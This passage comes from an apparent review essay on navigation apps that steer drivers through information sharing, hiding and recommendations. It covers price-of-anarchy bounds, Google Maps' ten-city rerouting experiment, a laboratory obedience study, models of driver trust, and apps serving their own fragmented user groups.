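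If the risky roads clear faster, uninformed drivers go where the planner usually wants them. When the planner wants a driver on the safe road, the driver sees the delays. In the example with the hour-long jam, she compares a 60-minute delay with none and takes the safe road. But she still chooses for herself, so in the example with delays of 20 and 21 minutes, she takes the risky road.

Such cases are what remains of the loss. Li and Duan prove that the price of anarchy under their scheme is at most

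1 / (1 − δ^(1/λ)/2),

which is 1.82 at δ = 0.9 with a driver in every period, and never more than 2. The proof arrives at this ceiling by supposing that the optimal policy could halve every later trip. In the example it can't. Selfish drivers' discounted total is 200 minutes, and sending two of them to the safe road at well-chosen moments brings it down to about 182. The scheme loses about 10 per cent there, far less than the bound allows.

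Drivers may also look at a second app that shares everything. If a share φ of drivers use only the planner's app, the ceiling becomes the larger of the bound above and 1/(1 − (1 − φ)δ^(1/λ)). The ceiling therefore doesn't change as long as at least half of drivers use only the planner's app. If only a fifth do, it rises from 1.82 to about 3.6.

The ceiling also holds for trips with several stretches, each with its own safe and risky roads, and for roads whose chances of switching condition fluctuate. These fluctuations reduce the worst-case loss from sharing, because the planner has less time to exploit a good road. But the scheme requires the planner to know the optimal policy, which is hard to compute when there are several roads and no end date.

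### Many drivers in the same period

Li and Duan also studied the more familiar case of many drivers setting out together, briefly in *Distributed Learning for Dynamic Congestion Games* and then in a longer journal article. In their model, each car adds a minute to the trip of everyone on the same road and also adds a delay for the next period. The app combines each road's reports by majority vote, so more cars give a more reliable answer. The travel cost includes a penalty for relying on few reports. Neither the drivers nor the planner knows how often a road is good in the long run, so they have to learn this too.

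Sharing all information does less harm when drivers set out together, because they spread over the roads to avoid one another and some explore without intending to. The worst-case price of anarchy is at least 2, but this lower bound doesn't grow without limit as it does with one driver at a time.

Drivers can still remain wrong about a road forever. In an example from Li and Duan, seven drivers set out in each period. The safe road takes 100 minutes plus one for each car on it. The risky road has an estimated delay of 110 minutes, plus a penalty of 20 because there are no recent reports. The app initially estimates that the risky road is good 34 per cent of the time, which implies that the jam there grows by 0.7 per cent a period, so nobody takes it and the estimate is never corrected. In fact the road is good 55 per cent of the time, and the jam shrinks by about 30 per cent a period on average.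 Under the optimal policy, some drivers keep visiting the road, and the app's estimate converges to the true figure.

Hiding all information again has an infinite price of anarchy. According to Li and Duan, so does deterministic recommendation, in which the planner fixes how many cars to send to each road and privately tells each driver where to go. They argue that a driver sent to the risky road learns only that the planner wants at least one car there, which is almost always true when there are many drivers, so the recommendation doesn't change her mind.

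This assumes that she ignores how many cars the planner would send in each condition. In the earlier example, the planner sent 25 of 40 drivers to the safe road on bad days and 15 on good days, and knowing this rule was enough to make drivers obey. So the failure seems to come from what drivers don't know about the planner's rule, rather than from the recommendations being fixed.

The proposed alternative splits the drivers at random in each period. One group gets no information and divides among the roads according to long-run averages. Each driver in the other group gets a random recommendation, with odds that depend on whether p is above or below a threshold. For example, the planner might recommend the risky road to 60 per cent of this group when p is high and to 20 per cent when it is low. If the two cases are equally likely, a driver who is recommended the risky road concludes that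 there is a 75 per cent chance that p is high. The planner adjusts the size of the groups to bring the number of cars on each road close to the optimum.

Li and Duan prove that the price of anarchy is always below 5/4. As the number of drivers grows, it approaches 1 + 1/(2(M + 1)), where M is the number of risky roads, which gives 1.25 for one road and 1.05 for nine. They also prove that no other way of giving or withholding information has a better worst case. That worst case arises when uninformed drivers all prefer the risky roads and crowd them even when those roads are in good condition.

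The weak point is the proof that drivers obey the recommendations. The condition on the odds ensures that a recommended road is more likely to be in the better state than in the worse one, but an obedience constraint must also include how many minutes the driver would save or lose in each state. If the road saves 10 minutes in the better state and loses 100 in the worse one, a driver who thinks the better state is 75 per cent likely should refuse.

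### Drivers who come back

Li and Duan (2024), in *To Optimize Human-in-the-loop Learning in Repeated Routing Games*, drop the assumption that each driver travels once. The same drivers travel in every period, remember what they saw and care about later trips. The model simplifies congestion by assuming that cars slow only those who use the same road at the same time, not those who come later. A single car is enough to reveal a road's condition.

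Suppose forty drivers choose between two roads, and each car adds one minute to the trip of everyone on its road. Let g be the number of minutes by which the risky road looks faster when both roads are empty. Selfish drivers put 20 + g/2 cars on the risky road, and the optimum is 20 + g/4, as long as both numbers lie between 0 and 40.

| How the risky road looks before traffic | Cars on it, selfish choice | Cars on it, social optimum |
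|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes slower | 0, or one who goes to learn | 5 |
| 20 minutes slower | 10 | 15 |
| 20 minutes faster | 30 | 25 |
| 40 minutes faster | 40 | 30 |

Crowding alone therefore produces both mistakes. Drivers neglect the road when it looks slow and swamp it when it looks fast.

Learning makes the neglect much more harmful. Suppose a failed risky road seldom recovers but stays good for a very long time once it does, and is far slower than the safe road while it is bad. Under full sharing, no driver wants to keep checking it. The planner would send a car regularly, and everyone would gain once a car found the road good. Li and Duan prove that the price of anarchy has no limit if drivers' horizon is long enough compared with the wait for a recovery. Hiding has the same problem and adds a lag of one trip, because drivers infer a road's condition from the last trip's traffic, as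 in the two-road model of Meigs and colleagues. With very many risky roads, at least one is almost sure to be good, and the loss from sharing disappears, while hiding can still nearly double total travel time.

The proof that sharing can be arbitrarily bad has a gap. In the proof, drivers never return to a road once they have found it bad. But if nobody visits the road, the shared p drifts back towards its long-run value, since everyone knows that roads eventually recover. The proof starts with p at about that value, and some drivers are willing to try the road then. If they tried it again, the loss would be smaller and might have a limit.

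They propose replacing sharing and hiding with user-differential probabilistic recommendation, which bases each driver's recommendation on what she saw on her last trip. The planner publishes how many cars used each road last time, but not p.

- Drivers who have just found a risky road good choose for themselves. They would go back whatever the planner said.
- Every other driver gets an independent random recommendation. If the road is bad, the chance of hearing "risky" is tiny, just enough to keep somebody checking. If it is good, the chance is large enough to bring the road up to the number of cars at which selfish drivers would settle.

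Suppose one of the forty drivers finds that the road has recovered and now looks 20 minutes faster, so that 30 cars would settle on it. Each of the other 39 then hears "risky" with probability 29/39, or 74 per cent. While the road was bad, the chance might have been one in forty. A driver who thought the road had a 10 per cent chance of having recovered will raise that to 77 per cent after hearing "risky". Li and Duan treat drivers as a continuous flow, so the chance of being sent to check a bad road can shrink towards zero, which makes the message almost proof that the road is good. With forty cars, at least one has to check the road, so the message would be weaker evidence.

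The planner aims for 30 cars, although 25 would be optimal. The scheme corrects too little exploration but not overcrowding, and the remaining overcrowding determines the bound on its inefficiency. With N risky roads, the price of anarchy is 1 + 1/(4N + 3), which is 8/7 for one road and about 1.02 for ten.

The last row of the table shows where 8/7 comes from. The safe road takes 40 minutes plus one per car, and the risky road, which everyone has just seen in good condition, takes one minute per car. All forty drivers take the risky road and need 40 minutes each, or 1,600 in total. Moving ten of them to the safe road gives the lowest possible total, 1,400 minutes, and 1,600/1,400 is 8/7.

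Li and Duan prove that no scheme without payments can improve on this, because no information about the roads will stop drivers from returning to one they know is good. But the proof leaves out threats, which could influence these drivers because they care about the future. The planner could rotate drivers through the ten places on the safe road and punish disobedience with permanent crowding, as in the earlier example with fifteen places on the good road. Drivers would obey if δ is above about 0.79. So 8/7 is the limit for planners who use only information about the roads, but a planner who could track and punish disobedience might do better.

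### Tests on Beijing and Shanghai traffic

Li and Duan tested each scheme on data from Baidu Maps, a Chinese navigation service. The table gives the extra long-run travel cost compared with the social optimum.

| Model | Trip | Sharing everything | Hiding everything | Proposed scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One driver at a time | Shanghai Station to Shanghai Tower | over 100% | over 180% | at most 20% |
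| Many drivers at once | Palace Museum to National Stadium, Beijing | about 75% | about 125% | under 2% |
| The same drivers returning | Two starting points to the Bund, Shanghai | about 20% | about 40% | under 5% |

To test selective disclosure, Li and Duan took readings of eight roads every two minutes for three hours on a weekend, 728 in all. Four of the roads matched the model's pattern of switching between a good and a bad state, and the rest behaved like safe roads. The North–South Elevated Road kept its state from one reading to the next about nine times in ten, but Middle Yincheng Road did so less than two times in three, so a report from there is almost useless to drivers after six minutes. Li and Duan fitted the model to these readings and simulated 100 runs of about three hours and twenty minutes each.

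The roads' behaviour comes from data, but the drivers are simulated. They hold the beliefs the model gives them and respond as the theory predicts, and no real driver received a recommendation. The losses of 20 to 100 per cent from sharing everything are also simulated. Li and Duan identify this policy with Waze and Google Maps, but they simulated a policy that always favours the shortest path and did not measure the effects of either app.

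The test with returning drivers also doesn't match its own model. Each run covers two and a half hours of a single rush hour, divided into five-minute periods in which about 158 cars set out on average. Drivers who used their last trip to judge the next would have to drive to the Bund every five minutes. If a commuter makes one trip a day and the road's state changes several times an hour, what she saw would be useless by the next morning, and she would lose most of her advantage over the planner.

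## Whether drivers follow: tests and assumptions

There is much less evidence about real drivers than about simulated ones. One laboratory study measured how often students followed routes from a scheme that meets the obedience constraints, and one large field experiment changed the routes that Google Maps recommended. Neither included recommendations to take a road that the driver should expect to be slower so that others could learn about it.

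### Recommendations in the laboratory

In *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games*, Zhu and Savla (2022) had 33 undergraduates at the University of Southern California each choose among three routes 100 times. One of five traffic conditions applied in each round. The screen showed how long each route could take under the different conditions, but not which condition applied. It also showed a recommended route and a rating out of five, based on how useful earlier participants had found such recommendations. After choosing, the student saw the actual travel times and rated the recommendation. Students took part one at a time, and the computer simulated all the other traffic.

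Following the recommendations saved time on average, and if everybody followed them, total travel time would be about 13 per cent lower than if drivers chose without them. The students followed about 87 per cent of the recommendations. The displayed rating started at 2.5 in every session and reached about 4.7 by the end of the last one. Students were much more likely to follow when the rating was high. The line Zhu and Savla fitted to the data gives a 39 per cent chance of following at a rating of 2.5 and 91 per cent at 4.7.

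These figures probably make the scheme look better than it is. The researchers had told the students to follow more often when the rating was higher, so the link with the rating partly reflects that instruction. The students' pay also didn't depend on their travel times. Each received $10 for turning up and up to $10 more for choosing as earlier participants had.

The study was also meant to test the two researchers' model of repeated driving without punishments, in which drivers follow recommendations less often the more they regret past ones. Regret is how many minutes slower the recommended route was than the fastest one. Across all 3,300 rounds, average regret did not predict the rating well. A moderate link appeared after the researchers dropped ratings below 4 and the half of the data with the least regret, but they had tried several cut-offs and chosen the one with the closest fit.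 The review slider also started at 5, and most students left it there more than half the time. Five of the nine who didn't showed a strong link between regret and the rating.

When asked afterwards, 21 of the 33 students said they had simply followed the recommendation whenever the rating was above a certain level, about 4.2 on average. So a planner may not need drivers who can work out whether each recommendation is worth following, as the drivers in the models do. Many people seem to go by reputation, which is easier for a planner to build but can be damaged by a failed experiment.

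Earlier laboratory studies of recommendations mostly used games with two players and two choices each, such as Chicken, in which both players do badly if neither gives way. According to Zhu and Savla, people in these games follow recommendations more often when they understand the rule behind them, trust the other player to follow and do better than they would without recommendations. They also cite a 2018 experiment by Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal, which found that recommendations are less effective when payoffs are unequal. Experimenting also has unequal payoffs. Under the best scheme for two mornings at p = 0.55, the experimenter gains almost nothing while everybody else gains about 15 minutes, so she may well refuse more often than the students did.

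The harm from disobedience depends on who disobeys. If the driver asked to test a road stays on the safe one, the planner can see this from her GPS trace and ask somebody else the next day. Disobedience does more harm when other drivers stray onto the road being tested. In the forty-driver example, the group loses 61 driver-minutes when a single car takes a bad road. If each of the other 39 drivers strayed onto it one time in a hundred, the expected loss would be about 225 driver-minutes. Zhu and Savla found that disobedient students chose among the other routes in a fairly stable pattern, so a planner could predict how many cars will stray onto a road and recommend it to fewer drivers. That would work for a planner who wants fifteen cars on a good road, but one who is sending a single car to test a road can't send fewer without sending none.

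### Google's ten-city experiment

The field experiment took place in ten large American cities, including Los Angeles, Chicago, Atlanta and Seattle, and Google researchers published it in *Nature Cities* in June 2026. According to Arora and Kreidieh (2026), in *The power of collaboration*, the team picked about 100 regularly congested road segments in each city. It then added a penalty to those segments when Google Maps compared routes, so that the app preferred an alternative with a similar travel time on similar kinds of road.

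For six months, each city alternated from day to day between modified and normal routing. The team switched whole cities because a driver who leaves a jam also helps the people who stay in it. If half the drivers had received modified routes on the same day, the other half would have had clearer roads too, and comparing the two groups would have missed much of the benefit.

Although fewer than 2 per cent of trips got a different recommendation, speeds on the chosen segments rose by about 2 per cent. Across all roads that gained or lost traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35 per cent, and by 0.5 per cent at the busiest times. The news site SFGate, quoted in Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026), reports a larger gain of about 4.6 per cent in places such as Los Angeles, where the team had targeted highways.

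The forty-driver example shows why so few diversions can help. When everybody knows that the risky road is good, the two roads take almost the same time, so the first driver a planner diverts to the safe road loses only 1.6 minutes, while the group saves 6.9. Each further diversion delays the diverted driver more and helps the others less.

The team also kept the changes small on purpose. Alexandre Bayen, a co-author at the University of California, Berkeley, told SFGate that "we only operated at the margin" because if traffic improves too much, more people start driving and the gain disappears.

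This is good evidence that an app can improve traffic by changing its recommendations, without tolls or the power to give orders. Enough drivers evidently followed the new routes to shift traffic. In Atlanta, cars moved from the central highway to many smaller roads around the edge of the city. Arora and Kreidieh do not report what share of drivers took the detours, and Roepel (2026) notes in *The Reason Why Google Maps Sometimes Gives You A Bad Route* that the study could not fully account for drivers who ignored the suggested route.

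The experiment provides much weaker evidence about whether drivers would follow a recommendation to test an uncertain road. Google already had travel-time estimates for the detours and chose them to spread traffic, so nobody had to find out whether a road was clear. The detours also took about as long as the original routes, whereas at p = 0.3, a driver who tests the risky road on the first morning expects to spend 105 minutes on it instead of 50 on the safe road.

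An older proposal would require a somewhat larger sacrifice from some drivers. Physics Today's *Centralized routing scheme could relieve traffic congestion* (2016) describes an analysis of rush-hour traffic in Boston, San Francisco, Rio de Janeiro, Lisbon and Porto, which found that total travel time would fall if some drivers took routes that made their own trips a few minutes longer. An analysis of traffic patterns can't show whether drivers would accept these longer trips.

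### Telling drivers about the experiment

Google declined to tell SFGate whether it had informed the rerouted drivers or the city authorities. The conservative site RedState complained mainly about the lack of consent, in an article titled *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent* (Smith, 2026). In Google's defence, Roepel points out that drivers could still pick another route, and the detours were supposed to take about the same time. But a driver who thinks the app is showing her the fastest route has little reason to look for another.

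The question also affects what a planner can learn from the experiment. In the models, the planner announces the rule beforehand, and drivers follow because they have worked out that following is in their interest. If Google did not announce its rule, the drivers in the ten cities followed out of habit and trust. An announcement might have made some of them more suspicious.

A rough calculation suggests that informed drivers might have reason to follow an app that occasionally experiments on them. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, cite a Google simulation of Salt Lake City in which the app cut its users' travel time by 6.5 per cent, or about two minutes on a half-hour trip. Suppose that one recommendation in fifty is an experiment and that a driver can't tell which one. Following every recommendation still saves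 her time on average if the experiment adds less than about 95 minutes to that trip. In the forty-driver example, testing the road at p = 0.3 adds 55 minutes, which is within that limit.

The weak point is the assumption that a driver can't tell when a recommendation is an experiment. A detour through ordinary streets looks like any other recommendation, but a commuter told to take a road that was under water yesterday will probably guess what the planner is doing. Experiments are therefore easiest to hide when they involve small delays on unremarkable roads, where there is also the least to learn.

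A planner could instead ask drivers for permission. Google Maps recommends fuel-efficient routes by default, even when they are slower, but users can switch this off (Hill, 2026, *Why Google Maps keeps sending you the long way*). A similar setting for experiments would let unwilling drivers opt out. Most drivers could opt out without much harm to the scheme, since the planner needs only one car at a time to test a road. However, the remaining drivers would have to test roads more often, and those who opted out would still benefit from the results.

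### Drivers who disagree about the odds

Hu and Ferguson study how much disagreement a recommendation scheme can withstand. They prove that a planner can always find a scheme that every driver follows, whatever drivers believe, provided the planner is free to recommend the division of traffic that selfish drivers would reach if they knew the road's condition. No driver would want to leave her recommended road even if she learned the truth. But this scheme only reproduces the traffic under full information, so the planner does no better than by telling drivers the road's condition. It also gives no driver a reason to go first on a road that even the planner knows nothing about.

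At the other extreme, Hu and Ferguson give an example in which the slightest disagreement with the planner can make a driver refuse a recommendation. There are two possible conditions. One road takes no time in the first and 2 minutes in the second, and the other takes 2 minutes in the first and 1 minute in the second. The planner can only recommend the first road to everybody, and believes the first condition has a one-in-three chance, so the two roads take equally long on average. A driver who thinks that chance is even slightly lower will refuse.

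The best scheme for two mornings is almost as fragile. At p = 0.55, it leaves the experimenter only 0.1 minutes better off than if she refused, so she will refuse if she thinks p is 0.549. The planner can make the scheme sturdier by letting in fewer cars, which gives her a faster trip on Tuesday. The table shows the loss from doing this when p really is 0.55, using the formulas from the forty-driver example.

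| Lowest p at which the experimenter still goes | Cars on the good road on Tuesday | Driver-minutes saved over both mornings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 19 | 584 |
| 0.54 | 15 | 528 |
| 0.53 | 11 | 439 |
| 0.51 | 3 | 160 |

Allowing for a driver who is two percentage points more pessimistic than the planner uses up a quarter of the saving, and allowing for four points uses up nearly three quarters. Hu and Ferguson saw the same pattern when they simulated random networks with five roads and five conditions. Allowing for a wider range of beliefs added more travel time, and the increase varied more from one network to the next. In some networks, no scheme of the kind they allowed could satisfy everybody once the range was wide enough.

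Disagreement can also make experimenting easier, because the planner needs only one volunteer. If the average driver puts p at 0.4 but one of the forty puts it at 0.6, she will test the road even if everybody hears what she finds. The planner then has to find her and make sure she goes alone.

### Trust after a bad trip

A driver may also doubt the planner. Brown, Nadendla and Das (2025), in *Iterative Recommendations based on Monte Carlo Sampling and Trust Estimation*, give each driver a trust score α between 0 and 1. When the app recommends a road, the driver's estimate of its travel time is

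α × the app's estimate + (1 − α) × her own estimate.

Her trust then rises or falls depending on her regret and whether she has been accepting recommendations, with recent choices counting the most. The app can't observe α, so it has to infer it from what she does. If she rejects a route, the app offers another, up to three in all.

In simulations of a single driver on a map of Sioux Falls, the app's estimate of her trust became accurate after about forty interactions. In another simulation with two routes through Manhattan, a driver with medium trust had trips about 3 per cent shorter than a driver who chose for herself. No human subjects took part, and the app's traffic information was always correct, so the results can't show how people react to an app that is wrong.

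The formula is still useful for working out how much trust a scheme needs. Suppose the safe road takes 20 minutes and the risky one is expected to take 28 before anybody has tried it. In a line of forty drivers, one who is told to take the risky road and fully trusts the planner expects it to take 11.1 minutes. If she puts a weight of α on that figure and 1 − α on her original estimate of 28 minutes, she follows the recommendation as long as α is at least 0.47. In a line of four, α has to be at least 0.81. A scheme with few drivers therefore needs nearly complete trust, while one with many can work with much less.

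The experimenter has the most reason to lose trust in the app. In that example, the risky road turns out to be bad 60 per cent of the time. She then spends 40 minutes on it instead of 20, while the other 39 drivers all get good advice. That averages half a minute of regret per driver, which would hardly change a public rating like the one in the laboratory study. But if drivers judge the app by their own experience, each failed test reduces one driver's trust. A planner with regular users should therefore avoid picking the same driver repeatedly, and has one more reason to pay the experimenter.

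Drivers sometimes follow bad advice, at least at first. In September 2026, Google Maps wrongly showed the A9, a main road in Scotland, as closed and directed drivers onto a single-track country road. Loupia (2026), in *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes*, reports that so many of them followed that residents of three villages in Perthshire could not leave home. The drivers could not easily tell that the advice was wrong, and some of the worst harm fell on people who were not using the app. Testing a road with one car at a time avoids this kind of harm, but a false report that the road is clear could cause it, because the planner would then send many drivers there.

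### Several apps, each with its own users

So far, a single planner has counted everybody's time. *Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games* (Wang and Anastasopoulos, 2026) studies several apps that each have a fixed group of users and try to minimise only those users' total travel time. Users follow a recommendation as long as no other route would save them more than a certain amount, called the tolerance.

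They computed an example on a network with a shortcut like the one in the informational Braess paradox. Forty drivers share two narrow streets that take one minute for each car using them, two wide roads that take 30 minutes each, and a shortcut that takes no time. At the social optimum, nobody uses the shortcut and every trip takes 50 minutes, but drivers who choose for themselves do use it and need 60. If drivers tolerate a loss of up to ten minutes, one app serving everybody can get close to 50, and so can two apps with twenty users each. The average trip takes about 53 minutes with four apps and about 56 with eight, and even unlimited tolerance would not bring these averages down to 50. Each app sends some of its users through the shortcut because it ignores the delay they cause to users of the other apps.

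The computation covers one small network, and Wang and Anastasopoulos do not claim that more apps are always worse. They assume that users never switch apps, but an app that often recommended slower roads might lose users to one that never did.

Rival apps cause a further problem when there is something to learn, because each considers only how a discovery would benefit its own users. The next table applies that objective to the forty drivers and two mornings. It assumes that each app can control which road its users take, that only one app tests the uncertain road, and that this app doesn't share the result.

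| Number of equal apps | Lowest p at which a test saves the app's own users time | Cars on the good road on Tuesday | Driver-minutes saved by all forty on Tuesday, if the road is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 24 | 1,066 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 18 | 1,004 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 10 | 710 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 5 | 403 |

At p = 0.2, a single planner would test the road and save 182 driver-minutes on average over the two mornings. With eight apps of five users each, none would test it. Below p = 0.50, the driver who would test the road refuses whichever app asks her, so an app would have to pay her, and a small app has fewer users to share the payment.

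Two apps might also test the road on the same morning, which doubles both drivers' travel time if it is bad. If each app can learn what the other's experimenter found, for example by watching traffic, each has a reason to let the other go first, as commuters do with their colleagues. Competing planners who interact every day may do better. Wang and Anastasopoulos cite a 2025 paper by Geffner, Karpas and Tennenholtz in which planners' responses to one another's deviations can keep traffic efficient, much as the threat of full information did for drivers.

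Tolerance also matters for a single planner. If the experimenter would accept an expected loss of ten minutes, the planner could put 24 cars on the good road whenever p is above about 0.51, instead of 0.563. Recommendations would then reach the social optimum over much of the range where they now fall short. But neither the laboratory study nor Google's experiment measured how much time people will knowingly give up to follow a recommendation.

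### When everybody uses an app

If every driver trusted the planner, it might learn less about the roads. Cornacchia and colleagues simulated the morning rush hour in Florence, Milan and Rome, using GPS records of private cars and the routes that Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom recommend. They varied the share of drivers who follow a service from none to all, in steps of 10 percentage points. The other drivers took roughly the fastest route, with random errors to imitate drivers' imperfect knowledge of the city.

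As more drivers followed recommendations, route diversity, measured by the number of road segments that at least one car used, rose very slightly and then fell. The fall began when between a quarter and a half of drivers followed recommendations, depending on the city and the service. When everybody followed them, the cars used 12 to 14 per cent fewer segments in Florence, 10 to 14 per cent fewer in Rome and 4 to 7 per cent fewer in Milan. In heavy traffic, the services cut emissions when few drivers used them, but with most services the benefit shrank or disappeared at high adoption, and in Rome some services increased emissions by as much as 9 per cent. A version of TomTom that aims to save fuel followed the same pattern, because it too chooses the best route for each driver separately.

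Cornacchia and colleagues regard these estimates as conservative, because cars that follow a service share the roads with cars that don't, which makes the two groups look more alike. The simulations also leave out live traffic, because the researchers asked the services for routes on future dates and so received recommendations based on typical traffic.

High adoption of an app affects experimenting because drivers who ignore the app sometimes try roads it doesn't recommend. Suppose that 400 drivers pass a side street every hour, and that each of those who choose for themselves turns into it one time in a hundred. If nobody uses an app, the chance that an hour goes by without a report from the street is about 2 per cent. If 90 per cent of drivers follow an app that never recommends the street, the chance is 67 per cent. The app then has to send drivers there on purpose to get the reports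 that used to come by chance. High adoption also makes this easier to arrange, because the app can hide those drivers among many more followers.

Cornacchia and colleagues assume that navigation services can't steer traffic towards the social optimum, because they can neither enforce nor predict compliance. Google's experiment has since shown that an app can move traffic part of the way there without enforcing anything. Its diversions also spread cars over more roads, whereas the simulations concentrated them, so an app that used such diversions regularly would collect more reports from quieter streets as a by-product. Those reports would come mainly from roads that the app already predicted to be about as fast as the main route. The diversions would still send no traffic to the roads it predicts to be slow, where experiments could be most informative.
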